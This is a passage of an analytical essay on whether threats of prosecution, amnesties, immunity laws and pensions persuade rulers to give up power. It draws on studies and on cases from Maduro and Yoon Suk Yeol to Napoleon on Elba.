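*The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes* (Nalepa and Powell, 2016) concludes that a strong international court, such as the ICC, can deter dictators from giving up power peacefully, particularly where the opposition has been violent. An opposition that has itself killed civilians has reason to honour an amnesty, because reopening the past could bring its own crimes to trial. A dictator can therefore trust its promise of amnesty more than one from an opposition that has committed no crimes. A strong international court undermines such an amnesty because it can prosecute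 both sides whatever they have promised each other.

*Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) gives predicted probabilities from a study of the years 1998 to 2007, which judged the International Criminal Court's strength by whether a country and its neighbours had ratified its treaty. Where the court was weak, a culpable dictator's chance of leaving office rose from around 50 percent if the opposition had killed no civilians to over 90 percent if it had killed 12,623. Where the court was strong, his chance was barely above zero, however many civilians the opposition had killed.

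The ICC of those years is unlikely to have caused a drop from 50 percent to almost nothing. It began work only in July 2002, and by the end of 2007 it had two suspects in custody, both Congolese militia leaders who had never governed a country. Ratification was also far from random. It was common in Europe and Latin America, where most dictatorships had already fallen, so the dictatorships left among the ratifiers may have been unusually durable for other reasons.

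In a 2011 post on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, James Hollyer concludes that joining human rights treaties helps the worst autocrats stay in office. Joining exposes them to prosecution if they fall. Hollyer suggests that an autocrat who willingly accepts this risk signals that he is determined to stay, and the opposition may give up trying to remove him. On this account, the threat of prosecution does prolong these autocrats' rule, but some of them have chosen it for that purpose.

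### Trials in the country next door

Rulers can also learn from how their neighbours' courts treat fallen regimes. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright asked whether human rights trials in neighbouring countries make a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy. They expected the answer to depend on whether the dictator shares power with a party or an army. After a transition, a ruling party can hope to compete in elections, and an army keeps its weapons. A personalist dictator, who rules through his own circle and has weakened both the party and the army, has nobody to protect him.

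Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, found that human rights trials in neighbouring countries made personalist dictatorships less likely to democratize but had no such effect on other dictatorships. An earlier version, Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011), *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?*, reports no detectable relation between these trials and the chance that one dictatorship would give way to another. That makes sense if dictators mostly fear courts under a democratic successor. It also counts against the explanation that trials happen to cluster in regions where regimes last longer.

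The direction of the result is also a little surprising. Democracy tends to spread between neighbours, and countries usually hold such trials after democratizing, so a country whose neighbours are holding trials would ordinarily be more likely to democratize too. Of the statistical studies, this one seems the most persuasive, because it predicted in advance which rulers would react.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

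Most rulers never face a rebel army, but many reach a constitutional term limit and then either leave or try to change the rules. In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, Baturo (2010) argues that the choice depends on what the president stands to lose. Presidents have more to lose where the public sector is large and corruption is common, and when they doubt that they will keep their immunity after leaving. Baturo's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits* covers how presidents around the world have complied with or defied term limits since 1960.

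The effect of fear of prosecution is hard to isolate because a president who has stolen a great deal has both more to gain by staying and more reason to fear prosecution if he leaves. In the formula given earlier, (p − q)(B − F) > c, theft raises B, the value of office, and lowers F, the value of life afterwards. B and F affect his decision only through their difference, so greed and fear predict the same behaviour. Separating them would require comparing presidents who are equally corrupt but differ in how safe they would be out of office.

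Staying in power is also dangerous. Freedom House (2026) warns that forcing undemocratic changes to a constitution may inspire coups against leaders who want to rule for life. Alpha Condé of Guinea changed his country's constitution in 2020 and won a third term, and soldiers overthrew him the next year. Few rulers come to harm after a regular exit, but most do after an irregular one, so a president who breaks a term limit because he fears jail risks a more dangerous exit.

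### The offers to Maduro

American prosecutors charged Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, with drug trafficking and "narco-terrorism" in March 2020. The reward for his capture began at $15 million and reached $50 million in August 2025. He received offers of exile during these years, according to press reports. In August 2024, after an election he had almost certainly lost, American officials reportedly discussed pardoning him if he stepped down. The White House denied making such an offer.

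In November 2025, with American warships off the Venezuelan coast, Maduro and President Trump spoke by telephone. Maduro reportedly said he would leave if he and his family received a full amnesty, the United States lifted its sanctions, and the ICC ended its case. Trump refused most of these terms. He reportedly gave Maduro a week to leave with his family for a country of his choice, but Maduro stayed. Reports in December described another offer of exile, in Turkey. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas, and two days later he pleaded not guilty in a New York court.

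The US indictment of Maduro did not prevent offers of safe passage. The government that had charged him could also drop the charges, so it had something to trade. But the indictment made safe passage without an amnesty less valuable, because Maduro would have spent the rest of his life abroad with a $50 million reward for his arrest, relying on his host not to hand him over to the United States. Trump also had no power to end the ICC's investigation into alleged crimes against humanity. Governments mostly can't bargain with a case before an international court as they can with their own charges.

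The indictment alone does not explain why Nicolás Maduro stayed in Caracas. He also reportedly wanted sanctions relief for more than a hundred officials and an interim government run by his vice-president, which suggests that prison was not his only concern. He may have thought that Trump was bluffing. Manuel Noriega of Panama behaved similarly a decade before Pinochet's arrest. American prosecutors indicted him for drug trafficking in February 1988, and in May the Reagan administration offered to drop the charges if he gave up power. He refused, and American troops invaded Panama in December 1989 and took him to a Florida prison.

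### Rulers who face their own courts

A ruler who fears only the courts at home can still find refuge abroad, and a successor who controls or can influence prosecutors may be able to stop a prosecution. Domestic prosecution is also much more common than international prosecution, but statistics on it can easily mislead because some rulers face trial precisely for having tried to stay in power. Anyone who counted such cases would find that prosecution and clinging to power go together, and might mistake the effect for the cause.

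Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in office and sentenced him to 27 years and three months, and he began serving the sentence that November. This prosecution cannot have caused his attempt to stay in power, because it was a response to that attempt, but fear of a different prosecution may have. In August 2021, already under investigation over other matters, Bolsonaro told a meeting of evangelical leaders that his future would be prison, death or victory. He had also seen his rival Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former president, jailed in 2018.

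The rest of his conduct fits the theory less well. He flew to Florida two days before his term ended, so he already had a refuge of sorts, but he returned voluntarily in March 2023 while the investigations were still running.

Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea knew that former presidents can go to prison, because as a prosecutor he had helped to convict two of them, Park Geun-hye and Lee Myung-bak. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

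South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution except for insurrection or treason. Yoon had more than two years of his term left, so he was in no immediate danger of trial before he declared martial law. The declaration was one of the few acts that could expose him to prosecution while in office. He may have acted partly to protect his wife, as he had repeatedly vetoed bills to appoint a special prosecutor to investigate her. The special prosecutor who later investigated Yoon concluded that he had wanted to remove his opponents and monopolize power.

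After he committed the offence, the threat of prison did affect his behaviour. He shut himself in the presidential residence, and in early January 2025 his guards turned away investigators who came to arrest him. The investigators returned with a much larger force and detained him on 15 January.

South Korea also fits poorly with the idea that jailing ex-presidents teaches their successors to stay in power. It jailed four of them between 1995 and 2018. Yet Lee Myung-bak left on time in 2013, Park Geun-hye accepted the court's order to go in 2017, and Moon Jae-in left on time in 2022 after seeing both of them jailed. Fear of prosecution seems to matter less where an incumbent has almost no chance of holding on to power. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, misjudged that chance when he declared martial law in 2024, and his soldiers were reluctant to enforce it.

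### Fewer massacres, longer wars

The case for prosecution rests mainly on deterrence. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions* (presented in 2009, published in 2010), Kathryn Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim compared countries that had recently emerged from dictatorship or civil war. They found that countries that prosecuted officials for human rights abuses were less repressive afterwards than those that did not, and concluded that trials did not make conflict worse.

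Krcmaric points out that their sample contains only countries where the transition had already happened, so it leaves out any dictator who refuses to leave because he fears trial. The study can therefore show that trials are good for countries whose rulers have gone, but it provides little evidence on whether trials elsewhere keep other rulers from going. Escribà-Folch and Wright made the same point in a friendlier way, arguing that both results could be true for the same reason, which is that trials make repression riskier for anyone who expects to leave power some day. A decade later, *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), which Sikkink wrote with five other scholars, still described the evidence on trials and amnesties as mixed.

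Krcmaric accepts that the threat of prosecution deters atrocities. Krcmaric's 2015 dissertation, also called *The Justice Dilemma*, reports that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. This estimate is less reliable than the one on exile, which compares leaders who had committed atrocities with leaders who had not. Any leader could commit atrocities, so the atrocity estimate can only compare earlier years with later ones. Mass killing also fell over that period for other reasons, including the end of most Cold War conflicts and most communist regimes.

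Compaoré is the book's example of a ruler restrained by the threat of prosecution. He had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when he tried to remove a term limit in October 2014. Crowds burned the parliament, around thirty people died, and he resigned and left for Côte d'Ivoire with French help. He had avoided a massacre and kept the option of exile, but his army's unwillingness to fight for him could equally explain both.

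Suppose both of Krcmaric's estimates are correct. Without any threat of prosecution, ten rulers at war each commit a massacre, and each war lasts four years, for a total of 40 years of war and ten massacres. With the threat, only two of the ten commit a massacre. Those two rulers' wars last about 7.7 years each, because they end at roughly half the usual rate, while the other eight wars still last four. The total is about 47 years of war and two massacres. Most people would accept about seven more years of war to prevent eight massacres. If the threat deterred only one ruler in ten, however, the result would be about 73 years of war and nine massacres, which looks worse than having no threat. So the case for prosecution depends heavily on the deterrent effect, the less certain of the two estimates.

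Joyce Leader, a retired American ambassador who served in Rwanda before the genocide, reviewed the book in Leader (2021), *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution*. She argues that governments should keep the threat of prosecution and find other ways to shorten the wars it prolongs, which may at least be less violent.

Governments would do best if they could threaten rulers with trial while they are deciding whether to kill, then forgive them when they are deciding whether to leave. Sutter noted the difficulty with this in 1995. A ruler who expects to be forgiven won't be deterred by the threat, but if courts never forgive, he has no reason to leave. Holding back an indictment during a crisis does not help, Krcmaric observes, because a court can issue one after the ruler has given up his army. Foreign governments that promise not to pursue him therefore face the same commitment problem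 as his successors at home.

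## Do amnesties and immunity at home persuade rulers to leave?

A ruler who stays in his country after giving up power relies on its laws to protect him from prosecution. That protection lasts only until someone with the power to change those laws does so.

### Who can undo each guarantee

A regime about to fall can grant itself an amnesty, but its successors have little reason to respect it once they no longer fear the old regime. A negotiated amnesty is harder to break because both sides gave something up for it. Snyder and Vinjamuri (2004), in *Trials and Errors*, describe the talks that ended Mozambique's civil war in 1992. Each side first insisted that the other answer for its crimes, and Catholic mediators broke the deadlock by suggesting that they forgive each other. After that, neither side could easily pursue the other's crimes without exposing its own.

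Parliament can often vote to lift a former president's immunity. Some outgoing regimes also reserve seats in parliament for their allies or stop elected presidents from dismissing army commanders. Others leave behind a whole constitution, which usually takes a large majority to change.

| Guarantee | Example | Who undid it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty a regime grants itself | Argentina's junta, 1983 | The new Congress | Three months |
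| Negotiated amnesty | Mozambique, 1992 | Nobody | Never undone |
| Immunity for former presidents | Frederick Chiluba, Zambia, 2002 | Parliament | Six months |
| Reserved seats and military autonomy | Chile, 1990 | Congress, with the right's consent | 15 years |
| A constitution the regime wrote | Chile, 1980 | Nobody, despite many amendments | Voters rejected replacements in 2022 and 2023 |

Chiluba had chosen his successor, Levy Mwanawasa. Critics called Mwanawasa a puppet, but within months he urged parliament to lift Chiluba's immunity. A Zambian court acquitted Chiluba of theft in 2009.

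### Constitutions that outgoing regimes leave behind

Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, tested whether a constitution kept from a dictatorship protects the last autocrat before a democracy. For 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004, they recorded whether he went into exile, was jailed or was killed within a year. This happened to 5 of the 54 rulers whose successors kept such a constitution (9 percent) and 14 of the other 59 (24 percent). The estimated gap is 15 percentage points in their simplest model and 19 once they control for wars and international crises. But the numbers are small, and in the raw comparison one more punished ruler among the 54 would have made the difference statistically insignificant at the usual 5 percent level.

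A new democracy might keep a constitution that favours its former rulers because replacing it requires a broad coalition, breaching it would give the old regime's officers a clear signal to act together, and ignoring the clauses the government dislikes would weaken the ones it needs.

Such constitutions may protect former rulers by keeping their allies in politics. Democracies that inherited one were 22 percentage points more likely to use proportional representation, which helps small parties of the old regime win seats, and their armies were about a third larger. In Bulgaria, the former communists held only 44 percent of the seats in parliament but still got the government to drop corruption charges against Andrei Lukanov, the last communist-era prime minister.

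A departing ruler can count as leaving behind a constitution without having designed it. B. J. Habibie of Indonesia counts, although nationalists drafted the constitution in 1945, when he was nine. Four western European prime ministers who left office between 1894 and 1911 also count, though they would have been safe under any constitution.

Strong regimes may also be able to impose a constitution and protect their leaders by other means. Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but do not otherwise affect the ruler's fate. They used the age of the state and the strength of the legislature under the dictatorship. But a country with an old bureaucracy and a working parliament may treat its former rulers better whatever constitution it has. Three of the resulting estimates also imply an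 impossible drop in the chance of punishment, of more than 100 percentage points, when only about one ruler in five faced punishment.

The study follows rulers for only one year after they leave office, so it counts South Korea's Chun Doo Hwan, who stepped down in 1988, as unharmed. A court sentenced him to death in 1996, and the president pardoned him the next year.

The sample also contains only rulers who lost power, so it cannot show that constitutions persuade anyone to leave. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much they could. In it, a ruler leaves if his trust in the promise is more than 30/22 times his chance of holding on. If an inherited constitution really raised a ruler's chance of being left alone from 76 to 91 percent, it would persuade those whose chance of holding on was between 56 and 67 percent. Weaker rulers would have left anyway, and stronger ones would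 still stay.

### Amnesties in civil wars

Most of the statistical evidence on amnesties concerns civil wars, where amnesties protect rebels more often than rulers. *Amnesties* (2026), by the peace agreement research consortium PeaceRep, counts 318 conflict-related amnesties in 94 countries between 1990 and 2023. Governments granted 44 percent of them during the fighting and outside any negotiations, often to persuade rebels to surrender.

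Geoff Dancy's *Deals with the Devil?* (2018) examines which amnesties in civil wars since 1946 were followed by peace. According to his summary of the results, *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, 60 percent of 297 amnesty laws came during the fighting. These did not make wars more likely to end, and wars with such amnesties lasted longer. He thinks rebels took the offers as a trick or a sign of weakness. Amnesties after the fighting stopped made a return to war less likely, but not if they forgave atrocities, as 77 of the 297 laws explicitly did.

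Governments choose when to offer an amnesty, which makes both results hard to interpret. A government that cannot win may offer amnesties to draw fighters away from the rebels, in which case the long war leads to the amnesties rather than resulting from them. A government that forgives its enemies after a war may do so when peace is already secure. Dancy's models try to correct for this selection, but their data do not include a government's private view of its chances.

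Dancy argues that forgiving atrocities teaches future rebels that extreme violence will go unpunished. Critics of amnesties for rulers make the same objection about later rulers. His results support it only in part, because they show that amnesties for atrocities fail to keep the peace, not that they make a new war more likely. In a 2026 working paper, *Pacifying Elites, Endangering Communities*, Alvarez goes further and argues that amnesties for rights abuses increase violence after a war, including ordinary homicide.

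Krcmaric's finding that brutal rulers became less likely to flee after 1998 suggests that some of them think about what will happen if they lose power, although defenders of amnesties can reply that a ruler planning a massacre seldom expects to need one. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell how much this matters. Suppose an amnesty would save 5,000 lives now, and 20 later rulers who hear of it each consider a massacre of 10,000 people. The amnesty would lead to more deaths than it prevented if it raised each ruler's chance of going ahead by more than 2.5 percentage points. Researchers could not detect so small a change with the existing data.

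Dancy also found no evidence that amnesties easing dictators out of power reduced repression afterwards. But these amnesties are mainly meant to get the ruler to leave, and his finding does not show whether they achieve this.

### Trials, amnesties or both

Snyder and Vinjamuri argue that trials can provoke people who are still strong enough to wreck a settlement. Macedonia's government ended a revolt by ethnic Albanians in 2001 with an amnesty that excluded crimes the UN tribunal for Yugoslavia could try. When the tribunal decided to investigate atrocities by the rebels, former rebels destroyed evidence of mass graves. Slav nationalists used this as a pretext to resume fighting and occupy Albanian-held land.

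A review of 32 civil wars from 1989 to 2003 concluded that "trials work best when they are needed least", where those who might wreck the peace are weak and courts are already sound. The review's results give amnesties only modest support. It counts nine wars as successes, meaning that peace held, abuses fell and democracy improved. Five of the nine had a formal or tacit amnesty, three had trials or a truth commission but no amnesty, and one had a truth commission for only part of the conflict. Combatants negotiated amnesties after eleven of the 32 wars, but only three of those eleven were successes.

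Snyder and Vinjamuri point out that the scorecard gives no credit to amnesties that stopped the fighting without bringing democracy, as in Angola. The comparison also probably makes amnesties look worse, and trials better, than they are, because negotiators grant amnesties where the losers are still armed and dangerous, while victors hold trials where the losers are beaten.

*Does Transitional Justice Work?* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2009) examined 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004. Used alone, neither trials nor amnesties had a statistically significant effect on human rights or democracy, and truth commissions were associated with worse scores. Countries that used both trials and amnesties, with or without a truth commission, improved. Olsen, Payne and Reiter suggest that where a regime negotiated its exit, an early amnesty keeps its supporters quiet while the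 new democracy is weak, and trials follow once the democracy is secure.

This would not encourage a departing ruler, because the sequence that seems best for his country is one in which his amnesty eventually fails. The better known this pattern becomes, the less likely an amnesty is to persuade the next ruler to leave.

One objection to this result is that some countries may have both trials and amnesties because their democracies survived, since a country has to stay democratic for years before it can hold delayed trials. Trials without amnesties are also rare, which leaves few cases for comparison. In Latin America, 8 of the 19 transitions included trials, and only one of those 8 had no amnesty. Olsen and her co-authors used a propensity score, an estimate of how likely each country was to adopt a given measure, in other analyses but not in this one.

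In a 2019 study of new democracies, Dancy and five co-authors found that prosecutions improved protection against abuses such as torture and killing, and that amnesties improved civil and political rights.

### Saleh's immunity

Ali Abdullah Saleh, who had ruled in Yemen since 1978, faced mass protests from early 2011. In March gunmen killed about 50 protesters in the capital, Sanaa. The next month Yemen's Gulf neighbours proposed that he hand over to his deputy, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, in return for immunity. By the end of May, Saleh had three times agreed and then refused to sign. In June a bomb in the presidential mosque burned him badly, and he spent over three months in Saudi Arabia. He signed in November, after the UN Security Council had called for a settlement on those terms and European governments had begun to discuss freezing his assets. He had been offered immunity since April,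 so immunity alone cannot have persuaded him.

In January 2012 Yemen's parliament, where Saleh's party had a majority, passed a law giving him complete immunity and protecting his aides from prosecution for politically motivated acts. He went to the United States for medical treatment and came back. He still led his party, which held half the posts in the new cabinet, and his son commanded the Republican Guard until Hadi broke it up.

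Saleh then allied himself with the Houthis, a northern rebel movement he had fought in six wars as president. In September 2014 they took Sanaa while army units loyal to him helped, or at least stood aside. The Security Council imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on him that November. The alliance broke down at the end of 2017. On 2 December Saleh offered to open talks with the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis, and two days later Houthi fighters killed him.

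No Yemeni court ever acted against Saleh, so his successors kept the promise of immunity. It did not keep him safe, because he went back to fighting for power. Snyder and Vinjamuri recommend offering dangerous losers a deal that leaves them "weak but secure", but Yemen's deal protected Saleh from prosecution and left him strong. The Houthis might have taken Sanaa without him, but his officers made the capture much easier.

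Yemenis who marched against the immunity law objected that it rewarded a killer. Defenders of immunity usually reply that a ruler in office already enjoys impunity, so immunity gives him nothing new, while the country gains his departure. That is true only if he gives up power, and even then, a ruler who can kill more people has more to bargain with. Mediators can reduce the reward by making immunity conditional on leaving the country, giving up party posts or returning stolen money. Such conditions would have better answered the objection in Yemen, but Saleh refused even the generous terms he was offered for seven months.

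### Chile's 1978 decree

In April 1978 Chile's military government decreed an amnesty for crimes committed between the coup of 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978, the period in which its agents killed most of their victims. The amnesty excluded the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former minister whom Chilean agents had killed with a bomb in Washington in 1976, because the United States was demanding action.

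Pinochet ruled for twelve more years after issuing the amnesty decree, which did not cover anything that happened in that time. He gave up the presidency in 1990 because he had lost a referendum in October 1988 and the other commanders would not help him ignore the result. The decree may have made defeat easier to bear, but nothing suggests that it was decisive.

Chile's elected governments lacked the votes to repeal the decree, and in 1990 the Supreme Court upheld it. Judges later found ways around it. In July 1999 the court accepted that a disappeared person whose body had not been found was, in law, still a kidnap victim. The crime had therefore continued past 10 March 1978, when the amnesty's coverage ended, so the amnesty did not apply. In November 2004 the court upheld prison sentences on this reasoning for Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, and some of his officers.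 In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the decree violated the American Convention on Human Rights when applied to crimes against humanity. Chile's Supreme Court also began to rely on international law, though the decree remained on the statute book.

Vinjamuri (2017) notes that challenges like these opened the way to trials in both Chile and Argentina. In Chile, the legal argument had been available for twenty years, and the change followed the retirement of judges appointed by the dictatorship, Pinochet's departure as army commander and his arrest in London. It is therefore hard to say how much the argument contributed by itself.

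Pinochet was 74 when he gave up the presidency, and a Chilean judge first charged him over ten years later. He died in December 2006 with charges still pending. If a ruler values each year at 0.9 of the one before, as in the earlier example, ten safe years are worth about 65 percent of permanent safety. An old ruler may consider that enough to leave. Contreras, who was fourteen years younger than Pinochet, died in custody with sentences totalling more than 500 years.

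### Yeltsin's chosen successor

Boris Yeltsin had reason to worry about prosecution in 1999. Swiss investigators and Russia's prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov, were looking into whether Mabetex, a Swiss-based construction firm, had paid bribes to people around Yeltsin for contracts to renovate the Kremlin. In May, the lower house of parliament tried and failed to impeach him.

Vladimir Putin, then head of the security service, had shown that he would help patrons in trouble. In 1997 he had reportedly helped his former boss Anatoly Sobchak, the ex-mayor of St Petersburg, leave for France while under investigation. In April 1999 he helped discredit Skuratov by publicly vouching for a video that seemed to show him in bed with prostitutes. Yeltsin made Putin prime minister that August.

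On the day Yeltsin resigned, Putin signed a decree that barred the authorities from arresting, searching or questioning Yeltsin. It also protected his home, car and papers. A 2001 law replaced the decree and allowed parliament to lift a former president's immunity over serious crimes. Russian prosecutors had closed the Mabetex case in December 2000, and Yeltsin lived undisturbed until his death in 2007.

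Yeltsin was ill, and the constitution required him to leave by the middle of 2000, so the guarantee advanced his exit by about six months. It may have mattered more because it removed any temptation to cancel the election. The decree probably added little to his safety, since Putin controlled the prosecutors and could have replaced the decree at any time. Yeltsin was safe because Putin owed him the job and expected to need the same protection one day. In December 2020 Putin signed a law that extended former presidents' immunity to acts committed outside their term of office and made it harder to lift.

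Choosing his successor worked for Yeltsin, but chosen successors are not always reliable. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan has lost most of the privileges he kept after handing over to his. Chiluba also chose his successor, Mwanawasa, who gained popularity by turning on his unpopular patron. Putin did not need to turn on Yeltsin to become popular, because he soon had a war in Chechnya and a growing economy.

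### Paying rulers to go

If rulers stay in office for money as well as from fear of prosecution, a payment might weaken the financial motive. In 2006 the Sudanese-British businessman Mo Ibrahim launched a prize that offered former African heads of state or government $5 million over ten years, followed by $200,000 a year for life. Winners must have come to power in a democratic election, governed exceptionally well and left when the constitution required. The committee often finds nobody who qualifies, and it chose only six regular winners between 2007 and 2021.

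There is no good evidence that the Ibrahim Prize has persuaded any ruler to leave. Its first winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, left office in early 2005, before the prize existed. Its rules also exclude the rulers who most need persuading, those who took power by force or have serious crimes to hide. And the $5 million prize is tiny beside what a corrupt ruler can steal. UN experts reported estimates that Yemen's Ali Abdullah Saleh had amassed between $32 billion and $60 billion, and even the lower figure is more than 6,000 times the prize.

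The prize could still matter to an honest president who faces a modest pension, but the effect would be hard to detect because such presidents mostly leave on time anyway. A test would have to compare African presidents who reached their term limits before and after 2006 with presidents elsewhere, and there are too few such cases to show a small change.

### What international law still allows

In November 1991 a Peruvian army death squad shot 15 people dead at a party in Barrios Altos, a district of Lima. When a judge began to investigate in 1995, President Alberto Fujimori's majority in Congress passed an amnesty for the security forces and then a law forbidding judges to review it. In March 2001 the Inter-American Court held in *Barrios Altos* that states may not use amnesties to prevent the investigation and punishment of serious violations such as torture, summary execution and forced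 disappearance, and that Peru's amnesty laws had no legal effect. Fujimori had fled to Japan four months earlier, and his successors accepted Peru's responsibility for the violations. In 2009 a Peruvian court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for this massacre and other crimes.

Barrios Altos concerned an amnesty that a regime granted its own agents, but the court later applied the same reasoning to one with popular support. In 2011 it ruled against Uruguay's amnesty for the military, which voters had upheld in 1989 and declined to annul in 2009, on the principle that a majority cannot waive a victim's right to justice.

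Many victims and their families do object to amnesties on this ground. El Salvador's president proclaimed an amnesty in 1993, a few days after a truth commission named officers responsible for atrocities. In a poll cited by Snyder and Vinjamuri, 55 percent opposed the amnesty and 77 percent wanted the perpetrators punished. The counterargument is that people who would die if the war continued also have claims, and they cannot yet be identified or polled. In a survey by the political scientist James Gibson, South Africans judged their amnesty necessary but unfair. He found that it would have seemed fairer if victims' families had been able to speak, if apologies had seemed sincere and if the state had paid compensation. Negotiators can write all of these into an amnesty, but few do. By PeaceRep's count, only 13 percent of amnesties require beneficiaries to contribute to truth, justice or reparations.

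Governments have not followed the courts very far. PeaceRep found that 41 percent of the amnesties in its database cover international crimes or serious human rights violations, while 26 percent exclude at least some of them. States have repeatedly refused to ban such amnesties by treaty, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions encourages broad amnesties for people who took part in a civil war. Peru itself enacted a new amnesty in August 2025 for soldiers and police accused of crimes in the 1980–2000 conflict.

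The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, does not mention amnesties, so a domestic one does not bind the court. Article 53 leaves some room for a deal by letting the prosecutor decline to investigate or prosecute if doing so would not serve "the interests of justice", though judges can review the decision. In a 2007 policy paper, the prosecutor's office distinguished the interests of justice from the interests of peace, which it left to other institutions, chiefly the Security Council.

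Article 16 lets the Security Council halt an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. A ruler relying on it would need a new resolution every year for the rest of his life, and any permanent member could veto it. The Council has never granted such a deferral to a ruler. In November 2013 African states asked it to defer the cases against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy. Seven members voted in favour, two short of the nine needed, and eight abstained.

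## How long do promises to pensioned-off sovereigns last?

Some sovereigns have given up their thrones in return for a treaty, a contract with the new government or an article of the constitution, usually with an income. These promises are much firmer than a yearly vote in the Security Council. Unlike monarchs who gradually became ceremonial without any bargain, these sovereigns had written terms, so it is possible to trace who kept the promises and who broke them.

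### Napoleon on Elba

In April 1814 Russia, Prussia and Austria held Paris with about 140,000 men, while Napoleon was at Fontainebleau with perhaps 20,000 to 50,000. When Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, arrived, Tsar Alexander had already promised Napoleon an island and a pension. Castlereagh disliked the plan but did not block it. According to his despatch, which Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, printed a year later, the promise was made in a hurry because Napoleon's troops were still largely loyal and many of his officers wanted a decent arrangement for him before they would leave.

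Under the Treaty of Fontainebleau of 11 April, Napoleon kept the title of emperor and received Elba, an island off the Italian coast, as a sovereign state for life. He also got 2 million francs a year in French government stock, a small warship and a guard of 400 volunteers. His relatives were to receive another 2.5 million francs a year. Austria, Russia and Prussia guaranteed every article and promised to make France do the same. Britain accepted only the clauses about territory, and Castlereagh added that it would answer only for its own acts.

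The money had to come from France, but Louis XVIII, the restored Bourbon king, paid nothing because he did not want to finance the man who had held his throne. *Sir Neil Campbell's Journal*, the diary of the British officer stationed on Elba, records that in December 1814 the island's chief administrator told Campbell that Napoleon's troops and ships cost a million francs a year, while Napoleon's revenue would not reach 400,000. Napoleon halved the salaries of some of his household and sold a barracks for 1,500 francs. He had also heard rumours that the allies meant to move him to St Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic.

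Campbell warned Castlereagh in November that Napoleon might cross to the mainland with his troops if his shortage of money went on, but would probably live out his life quietly if he got his income. In December he added that Napoleon would stay unless some great opening appeared in Italy or France. On his way home through Paris, Castlereagh urged the French to pay. On 26 February 1815 Napoleon sailed for France with about a thousand men, and by 20 March he was back in the Tuileries palace.

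It is doubtful that non-payment drove Napoleon to leave Elba. Castlereagh told the Commons in April, according to Hansard, that Napoleon had not complained of any breach when he left and had done so only later. Napoleon had also brought savings that historians put at nearly 4 million francs, enough to cover a yearly shortfall of 600,000 for about six years. Meanwhile, the opening that Campbell feared had appeared, because the Bourbons had become unpopular with the army and with people who had bought confiscated land. The unpaid pension and the rumours about St Helena gave Napoleon less reason to stay.

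Lord Liverpool, the British prime minister, excused the French for not paying Napoleon's pension because it was annual and a year had not yet passed. The Marquess Wellesley, a former foreign secretary, answered in the Lords that the treaty had promised stock, which Napoleon could have sold at once like any other creditor. According to Hansard, he also complained that the allies had trapped themselves, since honouring the treaty would give Napoleon the means to return to power and breaking it would offend the French officers who had pledged their honour to it. The same problem arises with any pension for a ruler who still has followers.

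Napoleon had no court in which to sue the French government, and none of the three guarantors forced it to pay, but he did have soldiers. After Waterloo, the powers signed a convention on 2 August 1815 that made him their prisoner in British custody. *Napoleon staring out to sea from his exile on Saint Helena* (Age of Revolutions, 2025) shows that Metternich signed for Austria, Nesselrode for Russia and Hardenberg for Prussia. All three had signed the guarantee in the Treaty of Fontainebleau sixteen months earlier.

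### The part of the treaty that held

The same treaty gave three Italian duchies, Parma, Piacenza and Guastalla, to Napoleon's wife Marie Louise, and after her to their son. This promise looked no safer than the pension. Spain's royal family had an older claim, Wellesley called the grant disgraceful, and Castlereagh admitted in April 1815 that the powers had discussed giving her something else. Yet the Congress of Vienna confirmed her as the duchies' ruler that June. Austrian troops brought her back after a revolt drove her out of her capital in 1831, and she ruled until she died in December 1847.

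Marie Louise was the Austrian emperor's daughter. Austria had guaranteed the treaty, had an army nearby and wanted a friendly ruler in Parma, so it had its own reasons to keep the promise year after year. She had also stayed away from Napoleon and threatened nobody.

In 1817 the powers agreed that Marie Louise's duchies would pass on her death to the Bourbons of Parma instead of her son. The boy was six and lived in Vienna under his grandfather's supervision, but some Frenchmen already called him Napoleon II, and none of the powers wanted him to have a state of his own. A single article had promised the duchies to her and then to him. The powers kept the promise to her for 33 years but dropped the promise to him within three.

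### Dukes, princes and murdered emperors

In a much older Chinese practice, the founder of a new dynasty would have the last emperor of the old one yield the throne in a formal ceremony, then give him a noble title, an estate, and permission to continue the sacrifices to his ancestors.

In 220 Emperor Xian of the Han dynasty gave up the throne to Cao Pi, the founder of Wei, and became Duke of Shanyang. He drew the income of 10,000 households, kept his own calendar and court ritual, and did not have to call himself Cao Pi's subject. He died a natural death in 234. The Sima family took the throne from Wei and founded the Jin dynasty in 266, but Xian's descendants kept the dukedom for more than forty years after that, until invaders killed the last duke in 309 as northern China collapsed into war.

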